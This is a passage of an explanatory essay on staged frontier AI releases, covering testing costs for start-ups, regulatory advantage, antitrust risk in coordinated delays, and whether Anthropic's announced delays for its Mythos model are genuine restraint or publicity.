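Suppose testing and paperwork cost $20 million per model, a figure made up for illustration. Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, so the cost would be about 0.1% of one quarter's revenue. A start-up with $200 million in the bank would have to spend 10% of it.

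Waiting would also cost the newcomer more. Anthropic can sell older models while it restricts a new one, but a start-up with only one model has nothing else to sell. If the start-up spends $20 million a month, it will spend another $50 million during a 75-day stage before it can sell to the public.

Critics suspect that large companies see staged release as an advantage. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that when rules are made for developers who can afford "armies of lawyers", those developers get to write them and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic raised $81 billion in its share sale and can easily afford government tests and embedded evaluators.

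But testing fees are probably not the main barrier for companies that want to build frontier models. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity in 2025, according to figures quoted by thezvi. A $20 million fee would be less than 0.3% of that. The fee would matter more to a company that had found a much cheaper way to train a strong model, which is the sort of new competitor customers would want.

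Access to officials may be a larger advantage than money. Khan warns that a regulator that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from the company with the most technical expertise. Established developers already meet officials and can ask what a vague threshold means, but a newcomer may not know whom to ask, particularly while the US framework remains secret.

Partner programmes can strengthen large companies too. Google competes with Anthropic but is also one of its shareholders and suppliers, and it was a launch partner for Mythos Preview. Smaller rivals had no comparable position. Big Technology's *Anthropic’s Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI’s Spud Next?* asked in April who gains most when a few already dominant companies get the strongest models first. A developer that includes such a partner for security reasons could limit it to defensive uses and deny its AI researchers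 access to the model.

A fair rule would apply to any newcomer whose model crosses the threshold, because that model could do as much damage as a large company's. To keep competition fair, regulators could charge fees in proportion to revenue, publish the threshold and give every developer the same testing deadline. They could also use public money to pay for a company's first review. These measures would cost little compared with training a frontier model.

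### Could agreed delays break antitrust law?

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's harms against its benefits, but they treat some agreements, including those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal whatever their benefits. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google privately agreed to hold back their next models for 60 days, a court might treat this as an agreement to limit output.

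A safety motive would not necessarily protect developers who coordinate their releases from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the society's ban on competitive bidding, even though the society argued that price competition would endanger the public. AI developers could reply that they want to make a product safer and still intend to compete on price and quality. A court might accept this for a narrow agreement on testing, but a shared launch calendar would be much harder to defend.

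Developers have several options that carry less antitrust risk. Each can publish its own threshold and follow it without an agreement. They can help an independent body write common tests, as companies in other industries do when they set technical standards. They can also jointly ask Congress for a law, which antitrust law generally allows even if the law they seek would hurt their competitors. If the government then imposed a waiting period, developers would not need to agree on one among themselves.

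Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or new legislation before giving the public more confidence in its safety work. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he was enthusiastic about independent auditors and hoped that other laboratories would build on OpenAI's "safety cases", written arguments that a planned training run is safe. One company can start using auditors and safety cases alone, so his remark does little to show that rivals could legally agree on release dates.

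Opponents already describe cooperation between developers as a way to limit competition. Freedom Bunker reports that after Amodei's September essay, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said laboratories should police themselves without a "cartel". Concern about exchanges of information has some basis. iPress.ua reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already share what they learn about preventing Chinese developers from copying their models. Preventing theft is legitimate, but the same work could protect the three companies from a cheaper competitor.

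Developers could reduce the legal risk by publishing safety information instead of passing it privately to rivals. OpenAI did this when it released its perplexity scores, which it considered competitively sensitive. Developers should be much more careful with launch dates, prices and customer lists, because rivals could use these to avoid competing, and they don't need them to decide whether a model is dangerous. A conditional rule would make private agreements less necessary, since a public body would set the threshold and apply it to each model separately.

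### Are announced delays just publicity?

Critics also doubt that all the announced delays are real sacrifices. The newsletter Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check Anthropic's delays, and it also points to the timing of the announcements. Anthropic first described the postponed training run as a risk in its October prospectus, then as an example of responsible leadership 11 days after its shares began trading. Tech Trenches admits that it cannot prove Anthropic planned the timing.

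One commenter quoted by Freedom Bunker accused Anthropic of missing its schedule and presenting the failure as "heroic moral restraint". He offered no evidence of a missed schedule, but outsiders would have trouble distinguishing one from deliberate restraint. They would also have trouble telling why a developer had staged a release. Big Technology asked whether "most dangerous" had become a way to advertise a model as the most powerful, and whether talk of danger concealed a shortage of computing power. Bloomberg noted in April that a restricted release let Anthropic ration its servers.

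The best reply to doubts about Anthropic's account is the evidence of the model's abilities. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi accepted the account in April because the company had shown real software flaws and secured the cooperation of major technology and security firms. He argued that the effort would quickly have backfired if the claims had been false. Later evidence supports much of this, including AISI's tests and the flaws that outside firms confirmed, although maintainers rated many of those flaws as less serious than Claude did. But proof of the model's abilities does not settle why Anthropic restricted it, since a dangerous model can also be good advertising.

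*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) acknowledged that Anthropic's warnings had led people to accuse it of hype and of trying to influence regulation for its own benefit. His November essay explicitly includes publicity in the company's strategy, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits join because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down, so that those companies will adopt it too. On this account, Anthropic needs people to hear about its restraint, so announcing it publicly doesn't suggest that the restraint is fake.

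The strategy may have influenced OpenAI, which was planning within days of the Mythos announcement to limit a cyber product to a small group of partners. But OpenAI had similar reasons to worry about hackers and may have made this decision independently. thezvi also points out that a company can set an example from second place, so the strategy does not by itself justify racing to build the strongest model.

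Amodei concedes in the November essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. Embedded evaluators could make announced delays easier to check. Before announcing any delay, a developer could give them its planned release date, test results and the condition for ending the restricted stage. The evaluators could then confirm that the model was ready and that a safety finding had delayed its release, without revealing the company's technical secrets.
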